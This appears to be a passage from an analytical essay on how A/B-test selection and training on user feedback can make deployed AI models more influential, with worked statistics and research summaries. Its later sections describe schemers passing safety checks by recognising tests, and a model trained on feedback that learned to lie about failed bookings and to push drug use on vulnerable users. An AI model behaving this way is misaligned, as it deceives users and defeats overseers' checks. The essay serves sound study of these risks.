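Animal breeders use a formula to predict how much one round of selection will change a trait, including traits they did not select for. For example, choosing cows by milk yield can also change their fertility. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much one round of selection changes the average outcome influence of deployed AI models. This change is called the selection response.

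### Adapting the breeder's equation

The breeder's equation predicts how far offspring will exceed the average of their parents' generation. It multiplies the chosen parents' lead over that average by heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes. If the chosen sheep are 10 kilograms heavier than average and heritability is 0.3, their lambs should grow to be about 3 kilograms heavier than average. The other 7 kilograms came from food, weather and luck, which the lambs do not inherit.

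Sampling noise has the same effect in an A/B test. Suppose five candidates have true next-day return rates of around 40%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each arm has 2,400 users, so chance adds an error whose standard deviation is also 1 point. The selection response then follows in three steps:

1. The measured rates combine both sources of variation, so their standard deviation is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 points. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the winner a measured lead of 1.64 points.
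2. Half of the variance in the measured rates is real, so on average half of the lead is real. The winner's true return rate is 0.82 points above the average candidate's, or 0.82 standard deviations.
3. Suppose influence and the true return rate have a correlation of 0.3 among the candidates. Each standard deviation of true return rate then comes with an average of 0.3 standard deviations of influence, so the winner has about 0.25 standard deviations more influence than the average candidate.

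In one line, the response measured in standard deviations of influence is

lead × accuracy × correlation = 1.163 × 0.707 × 0.3 ≈ 0.25

Accuracy here means the correlation between a candidate's measured score and its true score. It equals the square root of the share of variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between candidates.

If the next five candidates are variations on the winner and differ from each other as much as the first five did, the next round adds another 0.25 standard deviations of influence. Twelve rounds add about 3. Only about 1 in 650 candidates like the original five would have as much influence as the twelfth winner has on average.

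This total depends on new variation in each round. A team that tested 60 candidates in a single round, instead of five in each of twelve rounds, would gain only about 0.49 standard deviations, because the best of 60 is on average 2.32 standard deviations above the mean. Repeated rounds add more because each one starts where the last one ended.

For influence to build up across rounds, the winner's influence must also carry over to its successors. If half of the accumulated influence carries over to the next set of candidates, the total never exceeds about 0.49 standard deviations, no matter how many rounds follow. If 80% carries over, the total reaches 1.15 standard deviations after twelve rounds.

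### Varying the inputs

All the inputs above are illustrative. The table changes them and keeps the assumption of full renewal and inheritance.

| Change from the worked case | Response after one round | After twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 candidates instead of 5 | 0.12 | 1.44 |
| 20 candidates | 0.40 | 4.75 |
| Accuracy of 0.25 | 0.09 | 1.05 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
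| Correlation of −0.1 | −0.08 | −0.99 |
| 2 candidates, accuracy of 0.25, correlation of 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Testing four times as many candidates raises the response by only 60%, whereas doubling the correlation doubles the response. So the choice of metric usually matters more than the number of candidates. If the correlation is negative, selection reduces influence, as in the school district example.

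The correlation is also the hardest input to estimate. A team could test every candidate for influence before its A/B test and then compare the results with the live scores. But with 20 candidates, about the number that completed A/B tests in the Copilot project, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.66, so the team couldn't tell whether its selection was strengthening or weakening influence.

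There is better evidence that models vary in influence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models differed in persuasiveness, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Checkpoints from a single training run probably differ less than models from different companies.

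The formula also assumes that effects follow a normal distribution. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) shows that the best way to run experiments depends on whether most gains come from typical ideas or from rare, very large successes. Similarly, a few candidates may be far more influential than the rest. If so, most rounds will add less influence than the formula predicts, and an occasional round will add much more.

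### What published A/B tests imply

The worked case assumed that real differences and noise were equally large, but noise seems considerably larger than real differences in tests at Amazon. *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (Kessler, McQueen and Rokkanen, 2025) analysed up to 13,602 tests, all with at least 100,000 users or other units per arm. It compared raw estimates with estimates shrunk towards the average effect of earlier tests. Shrinking cut the squared error by more than 80%, and the paper's model predicted a cut of more than 95% based on the variation in the data.

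Shrinking helps this much only if most of the variation is noise. The measured cut implies an accuracy of at most about 0.5, and the predicted cut implies about 0.25 or less. Both figures are weighted mostly toward the noisiest tests, so many individual tests were probably more accurate. Many of the tests were also of small changes to a shop's pages, and two language models may differ more than two versions of a page do.

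These figures give a rough range for the Copilot project's two phases, which had 14 and 10 candidates. If each phase had kept only its top scorer, and influence had a correlation of 0.3 with the metric, the two phases together would have added 0.69 standard deviations of influence at an accuracy of 0.707, or 0.24 at an accuracy of 0.25.

Real effects in A/B tests are usually small. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that effects in thousands of experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing were rarely above 0.3%. At Airbnb, 250 search experiments over a year and a half raised bookings per visitor by 6% in total, with the average successful experiment contributing 0.3%. The gains from selection added up, as about 20 small successes together produced a much larger change than any single test did.

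Detecting such small effects takes many users. Under a standard rule, each arm needs about 16σ²/δ² users for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ, where σ is the standard deviation of the metric between users. For a return rate of 40%, a relative rise of 0.3% is 0.12 percentage points, so each arm needs about 2.7 million users. Noise therefore makes selection for weak influence much less effective in a small product than in a very popular one.

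Most tested ideas also fail to improve a company's main measure. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects estimates of success rates, which range from 33% at Microsoft to 10% at Netflix and 8% for Airbnb's search. If 10% of ideas work and the test has an 80% chance of detecting one that does, 22% of the statistically significant improvements are false. If the chance of detection is only 20%, more than half are false. Releasing a false winner adds no influence on average, because it won by chance.

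### The winner's curse

An auditor who treats a winner's measured gain as its real gain will overestimate how much selection has achieved. In the worked case, luck raises the winner's measured lead from 0.82 points to 1.64. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. Private tests on Arena can also produce it.

Small tests can greatly exaggerate an effect. One study of 919 website visits reported that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and their co-authors repeated the comparison in three experiments, each with at least 1.9 million users, and found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a later set of eight large replications of popular design changes. Every effect was substantially smaller than previously claimed.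 Only two were significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction.

The usual correction is to shrink the winner's estimate. If the candidates' true effects have variance σ² and the noise has variance τ², the best estimate of the winner's real lead is the measured lead times σ²/(σ² + τ²). In the worked case, this factor is one half. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) developed a version for Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. It leaves extremely large effects almost unchanged, to avoid hiding a rare but real success. They note that the bias in the winner's estimate grows with the noise and with the threshold for launching, and shrinks as the true effect grows.

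The winner's curse inflates the winning arm's estimate without changing the product itself. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that the loss from picking the wrong arm depends only on which arm the team picks. A team that shrinks all its estimates by the same factor will therefore release the same winner, with the same influence on its users.

Scoring rules can still change the strength of selection by changing what people test. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) models teams whose employer rewards them for raw estimates. These teams do best by running many small, noisy tests, some of which will look like large successes. As testing gets cheaper, they run more tests and try less ambitious ideas. Automating A/B tests could therefore weaken the selection from each test, even as the number of tests grows.

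In 2024, one part of Amazon's service began to judge tests by shrunken estimates. The number of tests fell by about 15% and launches fell by more than half, but the ratio of real differences to noise more than doubled. Kessler estimated that the value of testing rose by about 60%. The criteria for launching changed at the same time, so the new scoring may not explain all of these changes.

Increasing that ratio from 0.25 to 0.5 would raise accuracy from 0.24 to 0.45 and nearly double the selection response. If influence raises the metric, better statistics help a company find influential candidates as well as useful ones.

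### How much information a choice carries

Information theory limits how much information selection can provide, whatever the metric. Identifying one of n equally likely candidates takes log₂ n bits, and fewer if some are more likely to win. Choosing one of five provides at most 2.32 bits, and twelve such choices provide at most 27.9, far less than training can supply. A decision to launch or reject a single candidate provides at most one bit. If the company launches only 10% of candidates, the average is 0.47 bits, because rejections are common and so provide little information.

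A related limit concerns how unusual the winner can be. Rank every candidate that the development process could produce by its score, and let u be the share that a given candidate beats. A random candidate is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. The best of n is nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a random candidate to have a given u, because the other n − 1 candidates must all score lower. The average logarithm of this ratio over all possible winners is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

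ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.81 nats for five candidates and 5.91 nats for a thousand. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Researchers had often used this formula as an exact result for picking the best of n answers from a language model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper limit. The true distance is smaller when the same answer can come up more than once. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, choosing the better of five draws moves the distribution by 0.55 nats. More draws never move it beyond 0.69 nats, but the value given by the formula keeps growing without bound. The upper limit also applies to choosing among candidate models if a team draws them independently from the same process, and noise in the test can only reduce the distance further.

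If influence follows a normal distribution among the candidates, moving its average by s standard deviations takes at least s²/2 nats. One choice among five provides at most 0.81 nats, so it cannot add more than 1.27 standard deviations on average, whatever the metric. The increase of 0.25 standard deviations in the worked case requires only 0.03 nats, because the choice depends mostly on luck and on qualities unrelated to influence.

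The other guarantee applies when manipulative candidates are rare. If 1 candidate in 1,000 is seriously manipulative, a set of five has about a 0.5% chance of containing one, so a single round can't select one more often than that. Over twelve rounds, the chance that at least one set contains a manipulative candidate is about 6%, provided that such candidates don't become more common from round to round.

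The limits do not measure how much harm a choice can do. If training has produced one harmless model and one harmful one, one bit is enough to determine which of them the public gets. OpenAI's choice of HH, for example, carried only a few bits. A low limit means that selection is unlikely to produce a rare or intricate behaviour on its own, but it does not protect against behaviour that is already common among the candidates.

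### How noise hides weak influence

The crowdfunding example assumed that backers believed a forecast completely. Suppose instead that a forecast moves an event's chance by only a tenth of the forecast's own deviation from 60%, so that predicting 90% raises the chance to 63%. If d is the deviation, the average Brier score is

0.24 − 0.02d + 0.8d²

The term −0.02d is the reward for making the event less uncertain, and 0.8d² is mainly the penalty for exaggerating. The score is lowest, and so best, when d is 0.0125, an exaggeration of 1.25 percentage points. This moves the event's chance by an eighth of a percentage point and improves the score by 0.000125.

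A live test would rarely detect this gain of 0.000125. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, so its score has a standard deviation of about 0.098. If each arm has N independent events, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.098 × √(2/N), which equals the gain when N is about 1.2 million. The exaggerated forecast's scores vary slightly more, which raises N to 1.4 million. An 80% chance of detecting the gain would take about eight times as many events.

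The gain grows quickly as influence becomes stronger. If a forecast moves the chance by a fraction k of its deviation, the best exaggeration improves the score by 0.01k²/(1 − 2k), as long as k is below about 0.44:

| Share of the deviation that comes true (k) | Best forecast | Improvement in Brier score | Events per arm for the gain to equal one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60.6% | 0.00003 | 26 million |
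| 10% | 61.25% | 0.000125 | 1.4 million |
| 20% | 63.3% | 0.0007 | 60,000 |
| 40% | 80% | 0.008 | 1,400 |

Above about 44%, the best forecast is 100%. Selection by accuracy therefore rewards strong influence heavily but weak influence hardly at all. If both models forecast the same events, as in the public votes example, it does not reward weak influence at all.

Noise weakens selection but doesn't stop it completely. With 10,000 events per arm, a model that exaggerates optimally at k = 10% beats an honest rival about 53.5% of the time. Most individual results are close to coin flips, but over many rounds even this small advantage can favour influence.

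Selection by engagement is more sensitive to weak influence because it has no penalty for exaggeration. If flattery raises a 40% return rate by 0.1 percentage points, the full 0.1 points counts in the candidate's favour. That gain equals one standard error with about 480,000 users per arm. Halving the effect quadruples the number of users needed, whereas halving the forecaster's k from 10% to 5% multiplies the number of events needed by about 19.

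### How much a chatbot can change opinions

We can infer little about the effect on people from a response of 3 standard deviations until someone measures the effect of one standard deviation. For political opinions, the closest evidence is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment with 3,160 people.

The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

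| | Change in opinion, in standard deviations | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The estimate of 0.034 was only just statistically significant, and the 1-point change in support was not.

The hidden instruction had few chances to work. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. But the lack of chances doesn't fully explain the small effect, which was still only an estimated 0.068 among people the chatbot argued with. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings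 had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet they didn't change their minds any more.

These results allow a rough conversion from standard deviations of influence to changes in opinion. Ordinary candidates probably differ less in their effect on any one political opinion, because they have no hidden instruction. If one standard deviation of influence among them were a tenth of the measured effect, the 3 standard deviations gained over twelve rounds would shift opinion by about 0.01 of its own standard deviation, or roughly 0.3 percentage points of support. If one standard deviation of influence were as large as the whole effect, the shift would be about 3 points.

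Both figures assume that influence raises the live metric, but this kind of influence may not. Participants with the persuasive chatbot were 0.113 standard deviations less inclined to keep using it than those with the ordinary one, and they more often felt that it was biased. A company that selected candidates by how willing users were to continue would therefore select against hidden persuasion. The two groups did not clearly differ in how many messages they sent, but Velez and colleagues paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week, which could have hidden a drop in use.

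The experiment could also understate how much influence selection might add. The researchers told the chatbot to be restrained and changed only its prompt, and participants knew they were in a study and that they might see persuasive content. But the researchers also chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily, so effects on more polarised questions would probably be smaller.

Other kinds of influence need separate estimates. Hidden political persuasion depends on a topic that rarely comes up, but a chatbot can affect whether the user returns in every conversation. Flattery may also raise engagement, whereas political argument lowers it. The result for the open conversation suggests that selection could have larger effects in products meant to change people's minds or habits, such as sales assistants and health coaches, because their users have persuasive conversations all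 the time and a live metric can directly reward successful persuasion.

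## Comparing selection with direct training

A company that wants more users to return can choose among finished models by their return rates, or it can train a model with users' reactions as the reward. Either method can make a model more influential, but training looks much stronger if we compare how much information each can use.

### Counting bits

A company that chooses one of five candidates every month gets at most 28 bits of information a year. In reinforcement learning, one attempt at a task, called an episode, provides at most one bit if the reward is pass or fail. A training run with a million episodes can therefore provide up to a million bits, about 36,000 times as many as a year of monthly choices.

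Both figures are upper limits, and the real gap may be smaller. If a model passes only 1% of the time, most episodes end in the expected failure, so a million episodes provide at most 81,000 bits, which is still nearly 3,000 times as many as 28.

In other ways, selection and direct training are alike. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards, training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely and changes nothing after failed ones. Similarly, in a launch test, engineers propose a change and keep it if the live metric improves. Training may repeat this step a million times, while a product team might repeat it a few dozen times a year. On this reasoning, A/B tests have probably done little so far to shape how AI models behave.

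The argument's weakness is that it relies on the number of bits, regardless of what they are about. A million programming exercises with fixed automatic checks contain no information about whether users come back. If a company trains a model only on such exercises, a few bits from live tests may be the only information about influence that goes into developing the model.

### Why search without gradients becomes expensive

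A gradient shows how to adjust all of a model's weights at once. A live test gives only one score per candidate, and the developer has to guess which change produced it. If the developer tests every combination of ten values per weight, one weight takes ten trials, two take 100, and ten take 10 billion.

More efficient searches exist, including for models that influence their own data. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, treat each deployment as one play in a bandit problem. They measure regret, which is the gap between each deployed model's performative risk and the lowest possible one, added up over all deployments. If similar models have similar live scores, a standard bandit method guarantees that the total regret after T deployments grows roughly no faster than

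T^((d+1)/(d+2))

Here d is the effective number of dimensions the search must cover, which in the worst case equals the number of weights. Dividing by T shows that the average regret shrinks as T^(−1/(d+2)). To cut the guaranteed average regret to a tenth, a company needs 10^(d+2) times as many deployments, which is 1,000 times as many when d is 1, 100,000 when d is 3, and a trillion when d is 10.

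A company can do better if it keeps the data from each deployment and not just the score. With those data, it can calculate how any other model would have scored on the same cases. If nobody reacts to the models, one deployment is enough to find the best model, apart from sampling error. Jagadeesan and colleagues designed a method that uses this extra information, and its guarantee is roughly

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (Lε)^(d/(d+2))

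The quantity ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, and L measures how much the loss changes when the data shift. When ε is zero, only the √T term remains, and extra weights barely increase the total. Old data are enough to estimate what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the learning part of a score, but estimating the steering part takes repeated deployments. Finding the most influential model possible could therefore take a very large number of deployments. An ordinary launch decision only compares the candidates that the company already has, so it doesn't attempt this search.

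Under stronger assumptions, the search requires fewer people. *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) starts with the case in which the live loss is convex in the weights, or shaped like a bowl with no separate dips to get stuck in. The number of people a company must serve to reach a given accuracy then grows only in proportion to the number of weights. In the paper's main result, the loss is convex only as a function of the data that a model brings about. Doubling both the number of weights and the number of quantities that describe the data then multiplies the number of people required for the guarantee by about 64. If every weight in a language model counted separately, even the easier case would require an enormous number of users.

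### Evolution strategies

These guarantees seem to suggest that nobody could tune a large language model using scores alone. But Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did so for models with up to 8 billion weights. Their method works as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a different pattern of small random changes to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on the task.
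3. Convert each score into the number of standard deviations above or below the average of the 30.
4. Multiply each pattern of changes by its copy's converted score, average the results, and move the original model a small step in that direction.
5. Repeat from step 1.

Each update moves the model towards the copies that did well and away from those that did badly, so even the worst copies affect the result.

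The main task was Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers ran 500 rounds of training on 200 puzzles and tested the trained models on 2,000 others. Evolution strategies raised the score of a model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%. With the same number of scored answers, two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, raised it to 20.1% and 32.5%. Across seven models, evolution strategies added an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better of two GRPO settings.

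The advantage depends on the test, however. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) extended evolution strategies to models with up to 32 billion weights and compared them with reinforcement learning on mathematics. On school maths problems, reinforcement learning usually scored higher when models had one attempt at each problem, but evolution strategies scored higher when models had more than two. Evolution strategies also damaged existing skills less. Across three harder benchmarks, a model with 7 billion weights could no longer solve 24 problems that it had solved before training, compared with 106 after reinforcement learning. Most of the researchers on both papers work at Cognizant AI Lab, which develops evolution strategies.

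Even 30 copies may be more than necessary. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, used only two pairs of copies, with opposite changes made to the two copies in each pair. With 16 school maths problems per round, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached about 55% accuracy after 200 rounds, compared with about 47% in a separate measurement before training. The smallest model they tried, with 0.5 billion weights, did not improve on the same problems, so two pairs are not always enough.

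That run used far fewer than a million bits, yet it noticeably improved a model with 1.5 billion weights. The method uses only the difference between the two scores in each pair. With 16 problems, this difference has 33 possible values, so each pair provides at most about 5 bits, and all 400 pairs together provide at most about 2,000. A company that chose one of five candidates every month would need 72 years to collect that many.

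It is not clear why so few scores are enough. Qiu and colleagues suggest that language models may have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that relatively few directions of change matter for a task. In that case, the d in the bandit guarantees could be small even for a model with a huge number of weights. Flattery or persuasiveness could be just as easy to find by search, but none of these experiments used a score that depended on people's reactions.

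### Random variants of a trained model

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) describes a method with no repeated steps. It makes up to 5,000 random variants of a trained model, scores each on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50 and answers each new question by a vote among their answers. The method mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO with the same amount of training computation, although it used 50 answers per question while the PPO and GRPO models gave only one.

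Gan and Isola's explanation is that large trained models are surrounded by "thickets" of slightly different models, many of which are better at one task and worse at others. Among models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the share of random variants that beat the original grew with size. If this is right, selection could achieve more with larger models, because even accidental differences between candidates would include useful specialisations. Gan and Isola add that there may also be thickets of personalities, which would matter more for influence, but they did not test this.

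Dufour, Gardès and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in an October 2026 reply, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They left the weights unchanged and gave each variant a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. On 500 maths problems, this raised the score of a model with 7 billion weights from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of variants with altered weights. Sampling answers from the unaltered model and taking a vote, with no selection, gave 77.7%, so for a strong model most of the gain came from voting.

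| Experiment | Models scored | Problems per score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 15,000 | Up to 200 | From 10.0% to 60.5% on Countdown |
| Cho and Han | 800 | 16 | From about 47% to about 55% on school maths |
| Gan and Isola | 5,000 | 200 | A gain of 20.2 points on Countdown, with 50 variants voting |
| Dufour and colleagues | 1,000 | 200 | From 63.3% to 81.3% on harder maths, with 50 variants voting |

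A product team usually releases one model to everybody, so it can't combine the answers of 50 variants by vote. Gan and Isola's method worked much less well when they kept only the best variant. Their experiments are therefore better evidence for combining many variants than for selecting one.

Selection contributed more in weak models, but it did not always make them better at the task. On a test that asks which class a chemical reaction belongs to, one small model never scored above 6.9% with sampling and voting, whereas selected variants with altered weights reached 24.9%. According to Dufour and colleagues, the variants did so largely by giving the most common answer to 76% of the questions. Giving that answer every time would have scored 31.9%. A live metric could reward an equally shallow change. If users return more often to a model that uses more warm or confident words, choosing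 variants by return rate would favour those words, regardless of the quality of the advice.

### Why a launch test is weaker than an evolution strategy

Evolution strategies need many scores, and a computer can produce them quickly when the answers are known in advance. If each of the 500 rounds in the Countdown experiment were a one-week A/B test with 30 arms, the experiment would take nearly ten years. The 200 rounds with two pairs would take almost four years. Effects in live tests are also often so small that each arm would need millions of users to detect them.

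A launch test also makes less use of its scores than an evolution strategy, which combines all of them, so chance errors tend to cancel out over many rounds. A team that keeps only the winner learns little from the other arms, and if the winner was just lucky, the next round starts from a model that is no better.

The size of the lead also matters. Cho and Han found that when they first rescaled the scores in the usual way, their method's accuracy collapsed in all three model sizes and on both tasks they tried. With only two pairs, rescaling turns any difference between their scores into the same fixed number, so a trivial lead changes the model as much as a large one. A team that always releases whichever arm is ahead makes a similar mistake, because it treats a lead of 0.01 percentage points like a lead of 5. Requiring a minimum lead avoids some of this.

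Launch tests have one advantage over evolution strategies, which is that a single choice between two candidates can change a model's behaviour more than hundreds of evolution steps. An evolution strategy makes small random changes to copies of the model, whereas engineers build each launch candidate deliberately, often with different data or rewards.

Evolution strategies, which search by making random changes to a model's weights, may also avoid some tricks that would succeed under selection. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers and rewarded it only for length. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers penalised it for moving too far from the original model. Evolution strategies did not, perhaps because they reward the average score of many similar models, and a trick that works for only one exact setting of the weights scores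 badly on average. Choosing a single winner involves no such averaging, so it lacks this protection. Averaging, however, offers little protection against a general habit of flattering people, which would probably survive small changes to the weights.

### What live selection can reach

Some effects are easier to reward through selection than through training, partly because they are delayed. A user may exchange hundreds of messages with a chatbot before deciding to cancel a subscription. To train on that decision, a developer has to either work out which answers contributed to it or reward them all equally. An A/B test avoids this problem because each user stays with one candidate model throughout, so the developer only has to count the cancellations in each arm.

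An A/B test also scores users' reactions to the whole product, which includes the model, its prompt, its memory of past conversations, its tools and the page it appears on. Training usually adjusts the model with most of these missing or simulated. A new model might be harmless by itself but encourage dependence once it remembers users' personal problems, and only a test that includes the memory could reward or penalise the combination.

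Finally, selection can be applied to prompts and the choice of supplier, not only to a model's weights. Many companies build products on another company's model and can't retrain it, but they can still compare prompts and switch suppliers. For them, selection may be the only way live results shape the model's behaviour.

The distinction between selection and direct training could disappear. An evolution strategy needs only a score for each copy of the model, and a company could use the rate at which users return as that score. It would give each group of users a slightly different copy and combine all the results to produce the next version. This would be direct training on live outcomes, even though no step computed a gradient through the world.

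### Developers as part of the selection

When deciding whether to launch a model, developers look at the live metric, but they also read the model's answers, run safety tests and sometimes examine its internal activity. The behavioural selection model counts these checks as part of selection, so they can remove a motive that training rewarded.

For example, a developer can test a model by credibly offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that pursues reward for its own sake should accept, which would expose a motive that ordinary training had strengthened.

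The same checks can favour worse motives if developers can't recognise those motives. A model that acts to get deployed would refuse the offer, because accepting it would lead the developers to change or discard the model. A schemer, which pursues a long-term aim and treats deployment as a step towards it, would refuse for the same reason. Both should pass more of the checks than a model that simply pursues reward, unless they misjudge when they are being watched. Developers who keep retraining a model until it passes their tests may end up with one that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

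If a model sought deployment and knew that releases depended on return rates, it would have a reason, unrelated to helping users, to bring them back. This is a prediction about possible future systems, and selection for engagement can happen even if it is wrong. The behavioural selection model gives no probabilities and leaves out ways an AI's aims might change after training, such as through reflection or memories that many copies share.

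### Training directly on users' feedback

Training can quickly teach a model to influence users when the reward comes from them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using simulated users and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards. In each round, the model held conversations with another language model, which played the users and rated the answers. Training then made highly rated behaviour more likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely.

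In the conversations, users asked for help with a personal problem, wanted to book a ticket, considered doing something harmful such as trying a drug, or raised a political question. The starting model had safety training and behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Within a few rounds, it began to encourage drug abuse and violence in users who approved of such answers. When the booking tool failed, it learned to lie that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, because users rated it badly if it admitted the error.

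The researchers then made only a small share of users vulnerable. Even at 2%, the model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change. Adding safety examples to training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

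Real feedback may be less dangerous than the feedback in this experiment. The researchers had a language model write descriptions that implied a user was gullible or dependent, but real users seldom give such clear clues. They also designed the vulnerable users to reward harmful answers. The experiment shows that a model can learn to identify and exploit such users if they exist and their ratings are used in training, but it doesn't show how common they are.

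During training, the model could learn to single people out because each rating belonged to a particular conversation. An A/B test compares one average per arm, so it can't train a model to target particular people, but it can favour a candidate that already does. Suppose a candidate raises approval among the vulnerable 2% of users from 50% to 90% and changes nothing for anyone else. Average approval rises by 0.8 percentage points. With 100,000 users in each arm and one rating from each, that is about 3.6 standard errors, so the candidate would probably win. The experiment itself included a small selection step, because Williams and colleagues reported results for the checkpoint with the highest reward, the one they expected a developer to pick.

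Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that a learned reward scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that harder training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the original model's high-reward answers. For selection to increase sycophancy, the more sycophantic candidate models must tend to score higher. The first condition can hold without the second. For example, users might like individual flattering answers but tire of a model that flatters them every day. Training on their ratings would then increase flattery, while selecting models by whether users keep coming back over the long term would reduce it.

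### When training supplies a trait and selection keeps it

Selection and direct training often act on the same model, one after the other. Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and users approve of 60% of the flattering answers and 50% of the others. If the model learns in each round of training to imitate its approved answers in the proportions in which they occur, the odds of a flattering answer rise by a fifth every round. Flattering answers then make up 12% of the total after one round, 41% after ten and 81% after twenty.

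If a company saves the checkpoints from rounds 1 and 10 and tests them against each other, its choice between them carries at most one bit of information. But if the later checkpoint wins, the public gets a model that flatters in 41% of its answers instead of 12%. If reviewers notice the flattery and choose the earlier checkpoint, that choice undoes nine rounds of training. The GPT-4o update could be a case where the more flattering checkpoint won, since its training included a reward from users' ratings and it launched after a favourable A/B test.

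The table lists which route is likely to add more influence under different conditions. It assumes that influence raises whatever score the developer uses.

| Conditions | Route that probably adds more influence | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training uses many users' ratings of individual answers | Direct training | Each rating is tied to an answer, so the model can learn what works on whom |
| Training uses old records or problems with fixed answers, and launches depend on live results | Selection | The training reward doesn't depend on users' reactions |
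| The effect appears only after weeks, or depends on the whole product | Selection, unless the developer also trains on the delayed outcome | An A/B test doesn't need to trace the effect to particular answers |
| Only prompts or suppliers change | Selection | The company trains no weights |
| Few candidates, few users and weak influence | Direct training, if its reward depends on users; otherwise neither | Chance decides most launches |
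| Software tests many variants on users and combines all their scores | Both, because they become the same process | An evolution strategy can use a live metric as its score |
| Training makes a trait common in some candidates, and the trait wins live tests | Both together | Training supplies the trait and selection keeps it |
| Training supplies the trait, but reviewers test for it and can block a launch | Direct training, with selection working against it | A single rejection can undo many training steps |

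## Checking and changing the selection rule

A team can find out whether its live tests reward influence by hiding some predictions from everyone who could act on them. A hidden prediction can't change the outcome, so its score depends only on how well the model predicts. The model's score on the predictions people saw, minus its score on the hidden ones, is what it gained or lost through influence.

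### Comparing shown and withheld predictions

For forecasting models, the check has five steps:

1. Before the outcomes occur, every candidate records a prediction for every case.
2. A program randomly assigns each case either to one candidate, whose prediction people then see, or to a withheld group, for which nobody sees any prediction.
3. The team also keeps the withheld predictions away from software that could act on them, such as a program that ranks campaigns or sets prices.
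4. Once the outcomes are in, the team scores each candidate on the cases where people saw its predictions, and scores all the candidates on the withheld cases.
5. The team compares the two rankings, and the gap between each candidate's two scores.

In the crowdfunding example, model A, which doesn't influence outcomes, would score 0.24 on both shown and withheld cases. Model B, whose forecasts are self-fulfilling, would score 0.09 on shown cases but 0.33 on withheld ones. Lower scores are better, so B beats A on shown cases but loses on withheld ones, which means that its influence decided the result. With 200 cases of each kind, the 0.24 gap between B's two scores is about 7 standard errors, far too large to be luck. Random assignment also rules out the explanation that B happened to get easier campaigns.

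Withheld cases are efficient for comparing candidates because all of them can predict the same cases, so none gets an easier set by chance. A's lead of 0.09 over B is about 4 standard errors if both models predict the same 200 cases, but only about 3 if each predicts its own set of 200.

A model can also score worse when staff see its predictions. For example, if staff act on a sepsis warning and prevent the sepsis, the warning counts as wrong. Selecting models by their scores on cases where predictions were withheld from staff removes this penalty too.

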